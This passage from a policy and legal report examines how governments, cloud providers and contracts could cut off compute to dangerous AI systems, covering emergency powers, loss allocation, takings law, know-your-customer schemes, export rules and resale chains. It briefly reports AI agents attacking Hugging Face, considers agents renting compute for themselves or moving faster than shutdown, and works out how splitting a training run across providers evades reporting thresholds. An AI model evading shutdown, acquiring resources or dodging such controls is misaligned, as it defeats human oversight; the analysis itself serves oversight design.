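In the United Kingdom, ministers could try to use the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which lets them make emergency regulations if an event threatens serious damage to people, the environment or security. These can allow officials to take property, with or without compensation. The regulations take effect immediately but lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them. The government did not use these powers even during the Covid-19 pandemic, so it would probably hesitate to use them on a data centre.

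In 2026, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed a more specific power in an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. It would have let the government shut down a data centre or an AI system that posed a catastrophic risk. Data centres would have had to install the necessary equipment and hold regular emergency exercises, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. They would also have received as much notice as possible and could have challenged the decision in the High Court. Eleven MPs supported the amendment, but the government had not endorsed it. The bill as first introduced would already let ministers direct regulated companies, including large data centres, to protect national security from threats to their computer systems.

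Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 lets a minister authorise a direction to an infrastructure operator when a serious incident affects critical infrastructure and threatens the country's stability, defence or security. The direction can require the operator to do something or refrain from doing it. The minister can authorise one only if the operator is unwilling or unable to deal with the incident itself and other regulation is inadequate. An authorisation lasts up to 20 days, and an operator that complies in good faith is protected from claims for damages.

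The Act covers data storage and processing, so the government might use it to make a provider disconnect an AI agent that was attacking a hospital or a power company. The Act would be much harder to use against a customer that was only training a dangerous model, because no incident would have affected any infrastructure yet. The government has not used the Act on AI computing capacity in any well-known case.

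### What an order does to the contract

Most capacity contracts excuse a provider from supplying a service if the law forbids it. Each contract's wording determines how formal the government's demand has to be. AWS can act on a request from an official, whereas CoreWeave needs a binding demand before it can suspend service to OpenAI.

In 1976, a US appeals court took a position closer to AWS's terms, holding that informal government requests could excuse late deliveries. McDonnell Douglas had delivered about 90 jets late to Eastern Air Lines, partly because officials had informally pressed its suppliers to put orders for the Vietnam War first. A jury awarded Eastern about $24.5 million, but the appeals court overturned the award. The result might differ under a contract that expressly requires a binding demand, as OpenAI's does.

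If a contract does not mention government orders, the law on illegality and impossibility usually applies. While a valid order lasts, the provider does not have to do anything the order prohibits. A long enough interruption may end the contract. In 1918, Britain's highest court held that a contract to build a reservoir had ended after the government ordered the builders to stop work and sell their equipment, because any later project would have been too different from the original one.

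Many force-majeure clauses also list government action among the events that excuse a failure to perform, but they often do not excuse payment. A customer whose own misuse led to the government order would struggle to argue that the order was beyond its control.

The table below shows who would probably bear the loss if an order kept the customer with 1,000 GPUs from using any of them for 30 days. The rent for that period is $1.44 million.

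| Order | Contract | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| The provider must suspend the customer | AWS's standard terms | The customer, if AWS chooses to bill it |
| The provider must suspend the customer | Terms like CoreWeave's with OpenAI | The provider, unless the customer's own breach was the only cause |
| The provider must give the GPUs to the Defense Department first | Any, under the Defense Production Act | The customer has to find and pay for a replacement; the Department pays the provider for the GPUs |
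| The customer must shut down its model | Take-or-pay | The customer |

The last row matters most for the largest developers. A developer ordered to stop running a model can still legally pay rent, and the provider is still ready to supply the machines. If the Department of Homeland Security ordered a month-long shutdown of everything Anthropic ran on SpaceX's capacity, Anthropic could still owe SpaceX about $3.1 billion at the full rate. That would give Anthropic a strong financial reason to fight the order or put other work on the machines. Under some contracts, an order to the provider would shift part of the loss to the provider, which would then have its own reason to resist.

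### When the government might owe compensation

The US Constitution requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use. If officials used a provider's data centre for their own work, the provider would have a strong claim to compensation, while a customer that lost its reservation would have a weaker one.

The Supreme Court considered a similar loss in 1923. A company called Omnia had a contract to buy steel cheaply, but during the First World War the government ordered the manufacturer's entire output for itself. The Court held that the government had taken the steel, not Omnia's contract, and so owed Omnia nothing. A customer displaced by a rated order for GPUs would be in much the same position.

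A 1931 case could help some customers claim compensation. The government had taken over the output of a power company at Niagara Falls and cut off the water that International Paper was entitled to use for its mill. The Court ruled that International Paper's right to the water was property and that the government had to pay for it. A customer that leased a particular cluster might argue that it held a similar right. This argument would be harder for a customer that had bought a general promise of 1,000 GPUs, which the provider could supply from any building.

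If the government only orders the machines switched off and doesn't use them itself, a court would probably treat the order as regulation and consider how much the owner had lost, what the owner could reasonably have expected, and what the government was trying to do. Courts rarely award compensation when a government stops a harmful activity. In 1887, for example, the Supreme Court refused compensation to a Kansas brewer whose business the state had banned. A provider with an innocent customer would have a better case, particularly if the order lasted for months.

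Neither H.R. 9917 nor SB 1047 provides for compensation, so a company would have to bring a claim afterwards and might wait years for a decision. A guaranteed payment would make providers more willing to comply quickly. But if it also covered the developer whose system had caused the danger, the public would be paying for the developer's mistake.

### Should there be a dedicated power?

Lieu argued that AI is moving from answering questions to taking actions, and that the government needs "the clear authority and process" to shut down rogue models, according to Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026). The weaknesses of existing law support his case, because in an emergency officials would first have to find a foreign interest, a chip licence or a military need. Contracts are an unreliable substitute, since OpenAI's contract leaves the decision to OpenAI and SpaceX's exit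 from its deal with Anthropic takes months. A statute could bind every provider at once and protect those that comply.

Adam Thierer, of the R Street Institute think tank, doubted that the government could act fast enough to stop a cyber intrusion. He told Reason that officials were far more likely to misuse the power. He also worried that companies would treat the government's minimum requirements as sufficient and stop competing on safety. His objection about speed is strong if the Department of Homeland Security has to learn about an attack from the company, which would have 15 days to report it. It is weaker if the company's staff have already built and tested the shutdown mechanism, because they could use it without an order.

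Under H.R. 9917, a company could wait a week for the Department even to reconsider a mistaken order. If an order stopped all of Anthropic's revenue, the company would lose about $630 million in that week, based on its average revenue in the first half of 2026. The order would also harm Anthropic's customers, some of which might be hospitals or utilities. The bill requires the Department to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when it writes the rules, and it requires orders to be proportionate. But it does not automatically pause an order while a court reviews whether the Department has met those requirements.

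In February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the Defense Department had threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make the company remove safeguards from Claude. A government willing to use an old procurement law this way could also use a shutdown power to punish a company that refused its demands. This risk supports narrow triggers and quick court review. The episode also shows that abuse is possible without a dedicated shutdown power, because officials can look for leverage in laws with fewer safeguards.

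Companies could also move abroad. Thierer made this argument in Reason's *AI Relies on Data Centers* (2026) about a much broader proposal, a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez to freeze the construction of AI data centres. He said the bill could be called the "Hand China the Lead on AI Act". A power to stop particular systems in an emergency would give companies much less reason to leave than a ban on new data centres would.

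How easily a customer could escape an order depends on what the customer is running. A very large training run would be hard to move abroad during a shortage, but a finished model needs far fewer accelerators. Colgan and colleagues warned that more places can run a model than can train one, that these places are less visible, and that shutting one down will probably fail if the system can move faster than officials can find it.

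## Finding out who the customer is: know-your-customer rules

A provider that doesn't know who is behind an account can shut it down but can't stop the same person from opening another. An anonymous customer that lost its 1,000 GPUs could apply again the next day under a new company name, with the same model and data. Sanctions lists and court orders name particular people and companies, so a provider that has the wrong name for its customer may not realise that a sanction or order applies.

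Know-your-customer (KYC) rules require a business to identify its customers, normally before serving them. Banks have followed such rules for decades. As of late November 2026, no US rule appeared to require cloud providers to identify all their large AI customers. The Commerce Department proposed a rule for foreign customers in January 2024 but does not seem to have finished it. A narrower export rule, in force since 19 November 2026, puts pressure on data centres outside the US to find out which of their customers have Chinese parent companies.

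### An identity check, step by step

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) lists checks a provider might make on a customer, such as a company asking to rent 1,000 GPUs for a year. Much of the list is borrowed from banking.

The provider begins with the customer's legal name. It asks for proof of incorporation, a registered address, a tax number and a list of directors, then compares the answers with government registers. This confirms that the company exists, but a shell company, which has no real business of its own, would also pass.

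The next step is to find the *beneficial owner*, the person who really controls the company. The US definition that Egan and Heim used covers anyone who has substantial control or owns at least 25%. Five partners with 20% each would all fall below the ownership threshold, so the provider also has to ask who makes the decisions. Egan and Heim hoped that a federal register of beneficial owners, due to open in January 2024, would make shell companies easier to spot. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from reporting to the register, so it does little to help identify American shell companies.

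*Location* covers the customer, its parent company and the people who log in. The provider can compare the stated address with the IP addresses that connect to the account, though a user can disguise these by routing traffic through another country. The *source of payment* is harder to disguise, because a bank has usually identified the account holder. If someone else is paying for the customer, the provider should ask why. Egan and Heim suggested that a customer that can't explain its funding might lose access.

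The customer also states its *intended use* and names anyone it will sublet the machines to. The provider can rarely confirm the stated use, but it can check whether the order fits. A company that says it will run a small chatbot doesn't need 1,000 GPUs on the kind of fast network that training requires.

*Monitoring* continues after the provider accepts a customer. The provider already counts chip-hours for billing, so it can notice when a customer orders far more than its project should need, or switches from serving a model to training one. The provider also keeps *records* of whom it served and whom it turned away, which investigators may need months later. It sends the government a *report* on any customer that matches a high-risk profile, such as one on a sanctions list or one that wants far more computing power than today's leading models need.

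The last step is *refusal*. A provider can turn down a new customer without breaking a contract, but cutting off an existing customer may be a breach. Under terms like CoreWeave's with OpenAI, a failed identity check would not by itself allow a suspension. Checks are therefore much more useful to providers if they are completed before signing.

Egan and Heim also thought these checks could stop an AI system from renting machines for itself, because the provider would deal only with a real legal entity. That would block an agent that had only a stolen credit card, but not one that had taken over the account of a company that had already passed the checks.

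### How the proposal differs from bank rules

Egan and Heim wanted the US government to require these checks, but only for customers that use very large amounts of computing power. They measured this use in total operations, which a provider can estimate from the type of chip and the hours billed. The table below compares their plan with the rules for American banks.

| | Banks | Egan and Heim's proposal |
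|---|---|---|
| Who has to prove their identity | Customers opening an account | Customers at or above a threshold of total operations |
| What the institution can see | The amount, date and recipient of each payment | Chip-hours, type of chip and how the chips connect, but not code or data |
| Staying under the threshold by splitting | A crime, known as structuring | The provider has to detect it |
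| Regulator | The Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, with funding for 350 staff in the 2024 budget | A new unit in the Commerce Department |
| International coordination | A standards body and a network of 166 national intelligence units | None yet; the US would have to build it |

The threshold is meant to keep the scheme cheap. American financial institutions spent an estimated $40.7 billion complying with financial-crime rules in 2022. Egan and Heim suggested initially setting the threshold at the computing power used to train GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million. In 2023, that would have covered only a handful of models. They expected the number of models to grow because training requirements were doubling every six to 12 months, and wanted the government to review the threshold regularly.

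Banks largely ignored their duty to report large cash transactions from 1972 until 1985, when regulators fined the Bank of Boston $500,000. Reports then rose sharply, and customers became more evasive. Without inspections and fines, cloud providers would probably also largely ignore customer-check rules at first, since a provider that asks awkward questions may lose a sale to one that doesn't.

Egan and Heim preferred KYC to a ban on renting to Chinese companies. They argued that a ban would push those companies to use other suppliers or build their own computing capacity. They also pointed out that a provider can end rented access at any time, whereas a chip shipped abroad cannot be recalled. This second argument assumes that the contract lets the provider cut off the customer, and the largest customers' contracts may not.

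### Splitting a training run to stay below the threshold

A threshold based on total operations works only if somebody can add up everything the customer uses. Take a training run of 10^26 operations, the level at which the 2023 executive order required developers to report. In training, an Nvidia H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, which is well under half of its theoretical maximum because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. Ninety days contain 7.776 million seconds, so the number of chips required is:

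10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 7.776 × 10^6) ≈ 32,150

The run would cost about $139 million at $2 per GPU-hour. The table below shows what each provider would see if the customer divided the work equally.

| Number of providers | H100s at each for 90 days | Operations at each | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,150 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 100% |
| 2 | 16,080 | 5.0 × 10^25 | 50% |
| 3 | 10,720 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 33% |
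| 5 | 6,430 | 2.0 × 10^25 | 20% |

Egan and Heim proposed that providers set warnings at levels such as 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer whose total computing use equalled the threshold would just reach the 50% warning at each provider if it split that use evenly between two, and would reach no warning if it split it evenly among three.

Splitting a run across data centres slows it down, because the chips have to exchange results constantly and connections between data centres are much slower than those inside one. Egan and Heim gave this as a reason developers want a single large cluster. However, a developer could avoid the problem by using its providers one after another. It could train on 10,720 chips at the first provider for 90 days, copy the partly trained model to the second and then to the third, and finish after 270 days. If it could get 32,150 chips at each, it could spend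 30 days with each provider and finish in 90. In either case, no provider would record more than a third of the total.

Each of the three providers would receive about $46 million, and customers of that size normally negotiate with a sales team, so each provider would know the customer. The more likely failure is that none of them would know how much the customer is buying in total.

Providers could compare records, but US antitrust law may restrict what competitors share. Egan and Heim asked the government to publish guidance, noting that the antitrust authorities had already said companies could properly share information about cyber threats. Egan and Heim also suggested private set intersection, a technique that lets two companies find the customers on both their lists without revealing the others. It would work only if both companies had recorded the same person, so if a customer used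 a different shell company at each provider, the providers would have to compare beneficial owners to find a match.

The government could instead set a lower reporting threshold and add up each customer's use across providers itself. If every provider reported customers that passed 10^25 operations, a customer would need more than ten providers to stay hidden. But the customer with 1,000 GPUs would use about 1.3 × 10^25 operations in a year of continuous training, so the lower threshold would also cover companies that spend $17.5 million a year and many others that are nowhere near the frontier.

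A provider's total can also overstate how much computation a customer used to train a model. Developers run many experiments before the final training run, and Egan and Heim estimated that total use could be two to four times what the final run needs. A customer that reached 10^26 operations might therefore have trained a model with only a quarter of that amount. It might also have trained nothing, because serving a finished model to users on 32,150 chips for 90 days would produce a similar bill.

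### The 2024 proposal for cloud providers

US efforts to identify cloud customers began as a response to hacking. Foreign hackers were renting American servers, attacking from them and moving on before anyone could trace them. In January 2021, on the last full day of his first term, President Trump signed an order on malicious cyber activity that told the Commerce Department to make US providers verify the identity of foreign customers. That order led to the later proposal.

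Commerce took three years to publish a draft rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), from its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the department's export controls. By then President Biden's 2023 order on AI had added a second task, and Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains that the draft implemented both. The draft rule applied to infrastructure as a service, the legal term for renting out basic computing resources on which customers run their own software.

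The draft had three main parts. Providers would have had to run an identification programme for foreign customers and ensure that their foreign resellers did the same. They would have had to report foreign customers who trained certain large AI models. Commerce could also have imposed "special measures" banning or setting conditions on accounts from a particular country or held by a particular customer, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

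Only the special measures would have let officials cut anyone off. A provider could then have cited a legal prohibition instead of having to prove that the customer had breached its contract. However, Commerce could have used these measures only against foreign cyber threats.

A report on a training run would have included the customer's name, address, means of payment, email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses. Providers would have had to send it within 15 days of the transaction or of learning about it. If the provider had understood the order from the start, officials would have had about 75 days of a 90-day run left in which to act.

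The draft applied to models that could be used for malicious cyber activity and that met technical conditions to be set by Commerce. Until Commerce set those conditions, the 2023 order's temporary definition covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations on a cluster in one data centre with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations a second. A cluster of that capacity needs roughly 100,000 H100s at the 16-bit precision common in training, or half that number at 8-bit precision. The 90-day run on 32,150 chips would have passed the threshold for total operations, but its cluster would have been too small to meet the capacity threshold, so a foreign developer willing to wait three months could have stayed outside the temporary definition without splitting its work.

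President Trump revoked the 2023 order on 20 January 2025, which removed the basis for the reports on training runs. Commerce could still adopt the identity checks and special measures, because they rest on an order Trump issued in 2021, but it does not seem to have done so. FR Tracker's entry for *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* lists no final rule for the proposal, although the site pairs documents automatically and could have missed one.

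### Export rules that reach remote users

Commerce has since added customer checks to its controls on chip exports. In January 2026 it relaxed its policy on sales of Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips to China. It previously presumed it would deny licences for these chips, but now considers each application individually if the exporter meets several conditions (Federal Register, 2026).

Several of these conditions concern people who will use the chips remotely. The exporter must certify that the company receiving the chips will use "rigorous" KYC procedures to keep out unauthorised remote users. It must also list the remote users who are in China, Russia, Iran or five other places, or whose ultimate parent company is headquartered there. The receiving data centre must limit what it rents out, including for training and running AI models. The exporter may ship to China and Macau at most half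 as much of a product as it ships to American users.

These checks affect who gets the chips more than what happens afterwards. The company screening the remote users would usually be in China, where US officials would struggle to inspect its records or turn off the chips.

The November 2026 rule goes further, because it covers rented access to chips in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts that in the mid-2020s Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips but could apparently rent them in Malaysia or Singapore, which had both become leading importers. Under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that gives certain foreign companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's maximum speed multiplied by the length of the numbers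 it works with. The rule applies to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country.

An H100 has a rating of about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 chips. A data centre in Malaysia that rented 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company would exceed it. The rule counts capacity at linked data centres together, which makes it harder to avoid the limit by dividing one customer's chips between two buildings. Because the rule measures capacity rather than accumulated operations, a data centre can exceed the limit on its first day. At 4 × 10^14 operations a second each, 760 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, so the limit covers far smaller users than the one in the 2023 order.

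Suppliers must keep evidence of the data centre's own KYC checks, including checks on whether Chinese companies directly or indirectly own or control its customers. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the supplier must treat this as a red flag and resolve it before shipping, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). AWS's standard terms attach no such consequence to a refusal to answer.

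The rule also comes close to setting a deadline for cutting capacity. Data centres that already served such customers above the limit have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Those that carry on without one will "face future export restrictions", as quoted in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A data centre that needs new chips every year would take that threat seriously, but one that had finished buying them might not.

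Lawyers doubt that Commerce has the authority to do all this. BIS had long advised that providing computing capacity was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had also urged Congress to change the law, apparently because it thought it needed new powers. BIS now maintains that the practice has been illegal since 2023. A provider facing a penalty for what it did in 2024 could cite the earlier advice as an obvious defence.

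Even if the rule survives, it probably does not cover chips in the United States. It applies to exports and later transfers abroad, and moving a chip from a warehouse to a data centre in Virginia is not an export. A Chinese company that rented the chip over the internet would then fall outside the licence requirement, although sanctions and other controls might still apply.

The Remote Access Security Act would settle much of this by letting BIS regulate remote access directly, issue licences for it and impose penalties, though the bill itself sets no KYC rules. The House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026 (Wise, 2026, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*). The Senate had not passed it by 17 November (ABP Live, *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*). The bill will expire when this Congress ends in early January 2027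 unless the Senate acts first.

ABP Live, citing CNBC, reports that Nvidia has indicated it won't sell chips to customers that rent more than 50% of their GPUs to Chinese companies. This limit is weak for a large customer. A provider with 100,000 H100s could rent 49,000 to one Chinese developer, enough to complete a run of 10^26 operations in about two months. The government's limit is more than 60 times lower.

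### Shenzhen University's AWS account

In August 2024 Reuters reported, based on public tender documents, that Shenzhen University had paid 200,000 yuan (about $28,000) through a Chinese intermediary for an AWS account with access to Nvidia A100 and H100 chips. US rules barred exporters from selling these chips to China without a licence, but BIS's advice at the time was that renting them out was not an export. AWS said that it complied with US law.

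The sum would buy 14,000 GPU-hours at $2 each, enough to run eight GPUs for about ten weeks. In that time they could perform roughly 2 × 10^22 operations, 1/5,000 of the threshold in the 2023 order.

Most of the rules described above would not have caught the purchase. Egan and Heim's scheme would not have covered it, and neither would the 2024 proposal's reports on large training runs. The university's eight GPUs would also be far below the November 2026 limit, unless the data centre's other Chinese customers brought the total above it. The identification programme in the 2024 proposal would have suited the case best, because it had no minimum size and covered foreign resellers. If it had worked, AWS could have learned the university's name from the intermediary instead of from a journalist.

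This may not matter, since eight GPUs cannot train a frontier model and a university may have many harmless reasons to want them. But some specialised models, such as AlphaFold 2, need little computing power. A threshold high enough to spare ordinary customers will therefore miss a small project with a dangerous purpose. Egan and Heim accepted this and wanted other safeguards to deal with such projects.

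### What a name does not reveal

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Any cloud provider would have known who OpenAI was, so checking its beneficial owners would not have prevented or shortened the attack. Identity checks help when the danger comes from the customer, such as a sanctioned company or a known criminal group, but they do little when a respectable customer loses control of its own system.

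A provider that knows who its customer is still needs other evidence to find out what the machines are doing. Training and inference can both occupy thousands of chips, so the provider cannot distinguish them by chip-hours alone. Egan and Heim suggested starting with the type of cluster and the way its chips connect, which the customer normally specifies in its order. Network traffic might help too. A provider could use these signs to tell that a customer is training a large model, but not whether the model is for designing medicines or pathogens.

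Confidential computing further limits what the provider can see. AWS, Microsoft and Google all offer a version of it, which keeps the customer's data in a protected part of the hardware that even the provider cannot read. A customer may have good reasons to want this, such as protecting medical records or an unreleased model, but it would hide a dangerous project equally well.

American customers also fell outside most of the 2024 proposal. Providers would have had to establish whether a customer was foreign, but the full identity check and the reports on training runs applied only to foreign customers. The November 2026 rule has a similar gap because it depends on where a customer's parent company is. The medium-sized company in Colgan and colleagues' scenario, which loses control of an agent built for cyber operations, could be American and so pass both tests.

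Egan and Heim's scheme would include domestic customers. Most of the leading AI developers are American, so a scheme that covered only foreign customers would leave out those most likely to train the most capable models. Egan and Heim left open whether the scheme should also cover companies that use their own chips. They thought covering those companies might require a new presidential order, since the 2021 order dealt only with cloud services.

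### Privacy and the Constitution

Inspecting the workload would answer many of these questions, but Lu (2025) argues in *Compute Monitoring* that a law requiring it could violate the US Constitution. She considers it fairly safe, legally, for the government to make providers hand over names, payment details and usage figures, but much less safe to demand encrypted training data.

The Fourth Amendment protects people from unreasonable government searches, but it does not normally cover information they voluntarily give to a company. In 1979 the Supreme Court held that it did not protect the numbers callers dialled, because the telephone company recorded them for its own business. Lu reasons that chip-hours and account details are similar because providers need them for billing.

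The contents of a customer's files are different. Courts have found that passwords and encryption support an expectation of privacy, and in 2018 the Supreme Court declined to apply the older reasoning to mobile phone location records. No court has settled how these rulings apply to encrypted data in the cloud. Lu expects the protection to cover such data, but other scholars disagree. The legal scholar Orin Kerr, for example, argued in 2001 that encrypting a message no more creates a constitutional right than writing it in a foreign language.

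A provider that searches on its own initiative does not violate the Fourth Amendment, which binds only the government. Courts have accepted, for example, that Facebook and Microsoft had their own business reasons to look for images of child abuse. A provider that inspected customers' models only because a new law required it to might become an agent of the government, and would then need to meet the same standard as the police. Lu thinks the 2024 proposal avoided this problem because it required providers to report what they knew but not to search.

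That feature also weakened the proposal, because a provider that must report only what it knows has a reason not to find out. Confidential computing would give it an acceptable excuse. Officials would then receive the most information from the providers that monitored their customers' work most closely.

Lu's second objection rests on the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech. Courts usually let the government require a business to disclose plain facts, such as a customer's use of 10,000 chips for 90 days. A court might examine more strictly a duty to report whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack, because that is a judgement. Lu thinks the hardest duty to defend would be one to write software that breaks the provider's own encryption. The FBI made a similar demand of Apple in 2016 to get into a locked iPhone, but it found another way in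 before the courts had resolved the question.

National security is a strong reason for disclosure, and Lu expects courts to uphold a narrow duty to report facts. She recommends limiting rules to objective usage figures and developing tools that can prove a customer's compliance without exposing its data. She concedes that regulators may learn little about the danger from the figures that are easiest to collect.

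Her Fourth Amendment argument is also stronger for some customers than others. In 1990 the Supreme Court refused to apply the amendment to a search of a Mexican citizen's homes in Mexico, because he lacked a substantial connection to the United States. A foreign company that rents American machines from abroad might therefore have a weaker claim than a company in California. The government would have less legal freedom to inspect the work of American developers, which train most of the leading models, than the work of foreign customers.

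## Resale and replacement: how capacity passes out of reach

A provider can identify its customer and still not know who is using the machines, because the customer may have rented them to somebody else. Each resale adds another company that may have to cooperate to cut off the right user. A user who loses access can also try to buy capacity elsewhere. AWS tightened its limits on resale in 2025 and 2026, but other companies have built markets that make resale easier.

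### Who has a contract with whom

Several contracts can separate an AI company from the owner of the data centre that houses the large cluster it uses. TeraWulf, for example, owns data centres and leases space to Fluidstack, which builds and runs GPU clusters. The contracts are worth $6.7 billion over the first ten years, and Google guarantees $3.2 billion of Fluidstack's lease obligations, according to Paul, Weiss' *TeraWulf to Expand AI Hosting Agreements with Fluidstack*.

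One can map a chain by starting with the building and finding out who signed each contract. The table below shows a typical chain in which a different company fills each role.

| Party | Has a contract with | Whom it can cut off | Usually has no contract with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building owner | Chip owner or provider, as tenant | Everyone in the leased space | Reseller, AI company, end user |
| Lender | Chip owner | Nobody at first; it may take over chips or contracts after a default | Reseller, AI company, end user |
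| Chip owner | Building owner, lender, provider | The provider | Reseller, AI company, end user |
| Provider | Chip owner, reseller | The reseller and, under some terms, a single end user | AI company, end user |
| Reseller | Provider, AI company | The AI company | End user |
| AI company | Reseller, end user | One user's account | Building owner, lender, chip owner, provider |
| End user | AI company | Nobody | Everyone else |

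The building owner can shut down more machines than anyone else in the chain, but it knows the least about who is using them. The AI company can close a single account, but in this chain only the reseller and the end users could sue it for not doing so. Real chains are often shorter, as when SpaceX rents Colossus 1 directly to Anthropic.

Nvidia also has some influence over providers that have already bought its chips. It gives its "cloud partners" priority access to scarce chips and requires them to use approved environments, according to Mondaq's overview of GPU rental. A partner that ignored Nvidia's warning about a dangerous customer might lose its priority for the next generation of chips.

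### Transfers and discounts at AWS

The simplest kind of resale transfers a reservation to a new holder. AWS runs a marketplace where customers can sell Reserved Instances they no longer need. The reservation must have more than a month left in its term, and the seller must have held it for at least 30 days, paid any upfront charge and not bought it with a volume discount (AWS, 2026).

A dangerous user could not use AWS's marketplace for Reserved Instances to obtain a large cluster or to hide from AWS. Each account can sell at most $50,000 worth of Reserved Instances, or 5,000 of them, over its lifetime. At $2 per GPU-hour, $50,000 would pay for only 25 hours on 1,000 GPUs. AWS also records each buyer's name and address and can hold back a sale that it suspects is unlawful.

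AWS forbids customers to transfer Savings Plans or Capacity Blocks, or to buy Capacity Blocks through a third party. In July 2026 it also banned the resale of On-Demand Capacity Reservations, according to ConductAtlas. If AWS suspects resale, it can cancel the purchase or terminate the machines running on the reservation. This gives AWS another way to remove an unknown user, and it does not have to show that the user is dangerous.

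Resellers used to buy discounted commitments and pool them among several customers. AWS ended this practice on 1 June 2025, and told CIO Dive that it had designed the discounts for "a single end customer's" long-term use. A reseller can still buy a commitment for a customer, but it has to be in that customer's name and appear on that customer's bill, according to Spencer Pingry of the cost-management firm Cloud Capital. AWSInsider's *Firms Seize on AWS Policy Change Disrupting Cloud FinOps* (2025) reported that the change disrupted many resellers' business models. Google Cloud appears to have added a warning in June 2025 about sharing billing accounts between customers.

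AWS made the change for commercial reasons, but the change also makes AWS more likely to learn who the end customer is. It restricts discounts but not access to machines, so a reseller willing to pay full price could still serve several customers through one account. A company can still share commitments among its own accounts. AWS's *Savings Plans and Reserved Instances Group Sharing is now generally available* (2025) describes a tool for choosing which of those accounts benefit.

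### Subleases, brokers and finished services

In a sublease, the customer keeps its contract with the provider and rents some of the machines to someone else. The provider still bills only the original customer. San Francisco Compute (SF Compute) says it began this way, as an AI developer that bought too large a cluster and had to sublease it or go out of business.

SF Compute now runs a market where customers can resell capacity they are not using. It says contracts range from one machine for one hour to thousands of machines for several years. Customers recover an average of 25% of what they pay, so SF Compute calculates that a GPU bought at $4.50 an hour has a net cost of $3.375. A developer that paused its research could use such a market to recover some of its rent, but the buyer might use the GPUs for equally risky work.

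San Francisco Compute's *Terms of Service* (2025) allow resale only on its own market and with its permission. Each listing gives the price, start time, duration, number and type of machines, and region, but does not have to name the buyer's project. SF Compute requires customers to open an account and promise that they are not under sanctions, but it gives no warranty about their identity or conduct. A seller therefore has to rely on SF Compute's checks without any promise that they work.

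Capacity can also pass to users through a finished AI service, as when someone pays for a chatbot that runs on rented accelerators. AWS bans unauthorised resale of its services but lets customers build products on them for their own users. Similarly, a customer running Microsoft software on AWS machines may resell part of a machine if it has added its own applications or "primary and significant functionality". A general ban on reselling GPUs would therefore not cover most of these services, and extending the ban to them would stop most AI companies from using the cloud.

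### Assignment, change of control and flow-down

*Assignment* means transferring a contract, or rights under it, to another company. Under AWS's customer agreement, an assignment is void without AWS's written consent. AWS consents in advance to the transfer of a whole account if the parties meet its published requirements.

A buyer may be able to avoid an assignment clause by buying the customer rather than its contract. For example, the buyer's subsidiary could merge into the customer, which would survive and keep its contracts. Whether this counts as an assignment depends on the wording and the governing law, according to a separate Mondaq article on acquisitions of AI companies. Many contracts therefore require consent for any *change of control*, and some also restrict transfers to the provider's competitors. If the customer changes hands without consent, a contract may let the provider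 demand all remaining committed payments, which would be $8.76 million for the 1,000 GPUs with half a year left.

Providers wrote these clauses mainly to protect their prices and keep capacity from competitors, but they can also use them to examine a new owner. A provider with sole discretion over consent can refuse because of a safety concern it cannot prove. If the contract says consent may not be unreasonably withheld, the provider will probably need evidence, such as attacks launched from the buyer's earlier accounts.

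A *flow-down* clause requires a customer that resells capacity to impose the provider's rules on its buyers. An older AWS agreement, filed with the SEC, required customers to keep their contracts with end users consistent with AWS's terms. The end-user clause in the current agreement omits this requirement. A reseller could therefore have to suspend a violator immediately under AWS's terms, even though its own contract gives the violator 30 days to fix the problem.

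The provider can avoid that conflict by getting the reseller's customer to accept its terms directly. Under AWS's *Distribution Seller Program Terms* (2021), AWS's services reach the end customer through a distributor and a seller, but the seller can arrange for the end customer to have its own terms with AWS. AWS's customer licence terms, as published by the Dutch cloud company Fundaments, list grounds for suspension that cover both the reseller's customer and that customer's users. Similarly, under CoreWeave's contract with Meta, a Meta affiliate that orders capacity is bound as if it had signed the original agreement, so CoreWeave has a contract with the company that placed the order.

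SF Compute's terms also allow both the company and its service providers to suspend a customer immediately if they reasonably believe the customer has broken the terms. SF Compute can also cut off a customer to avoid breaching or losing a contract with one of its own suppliers. If a data-centre company threatened to stop supplying SF Compute because of one dangerous customer, the threat itself could justify cutting that customer off. The customer would still owe its fees.

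### When a lender or guarantor takes over

Lenders and guarantors often want the right to take over a contract if the company they backed defaults. These step-in rights are meant to keep payments coming. TeraWulf told investors that Google can pay the rent Fluidstack owes and take over the lease as tenant. Under two further agreements, other companies that provide property for use in the building can remedy a default by Fluidstack and, in certain circumstances, take over the leases.

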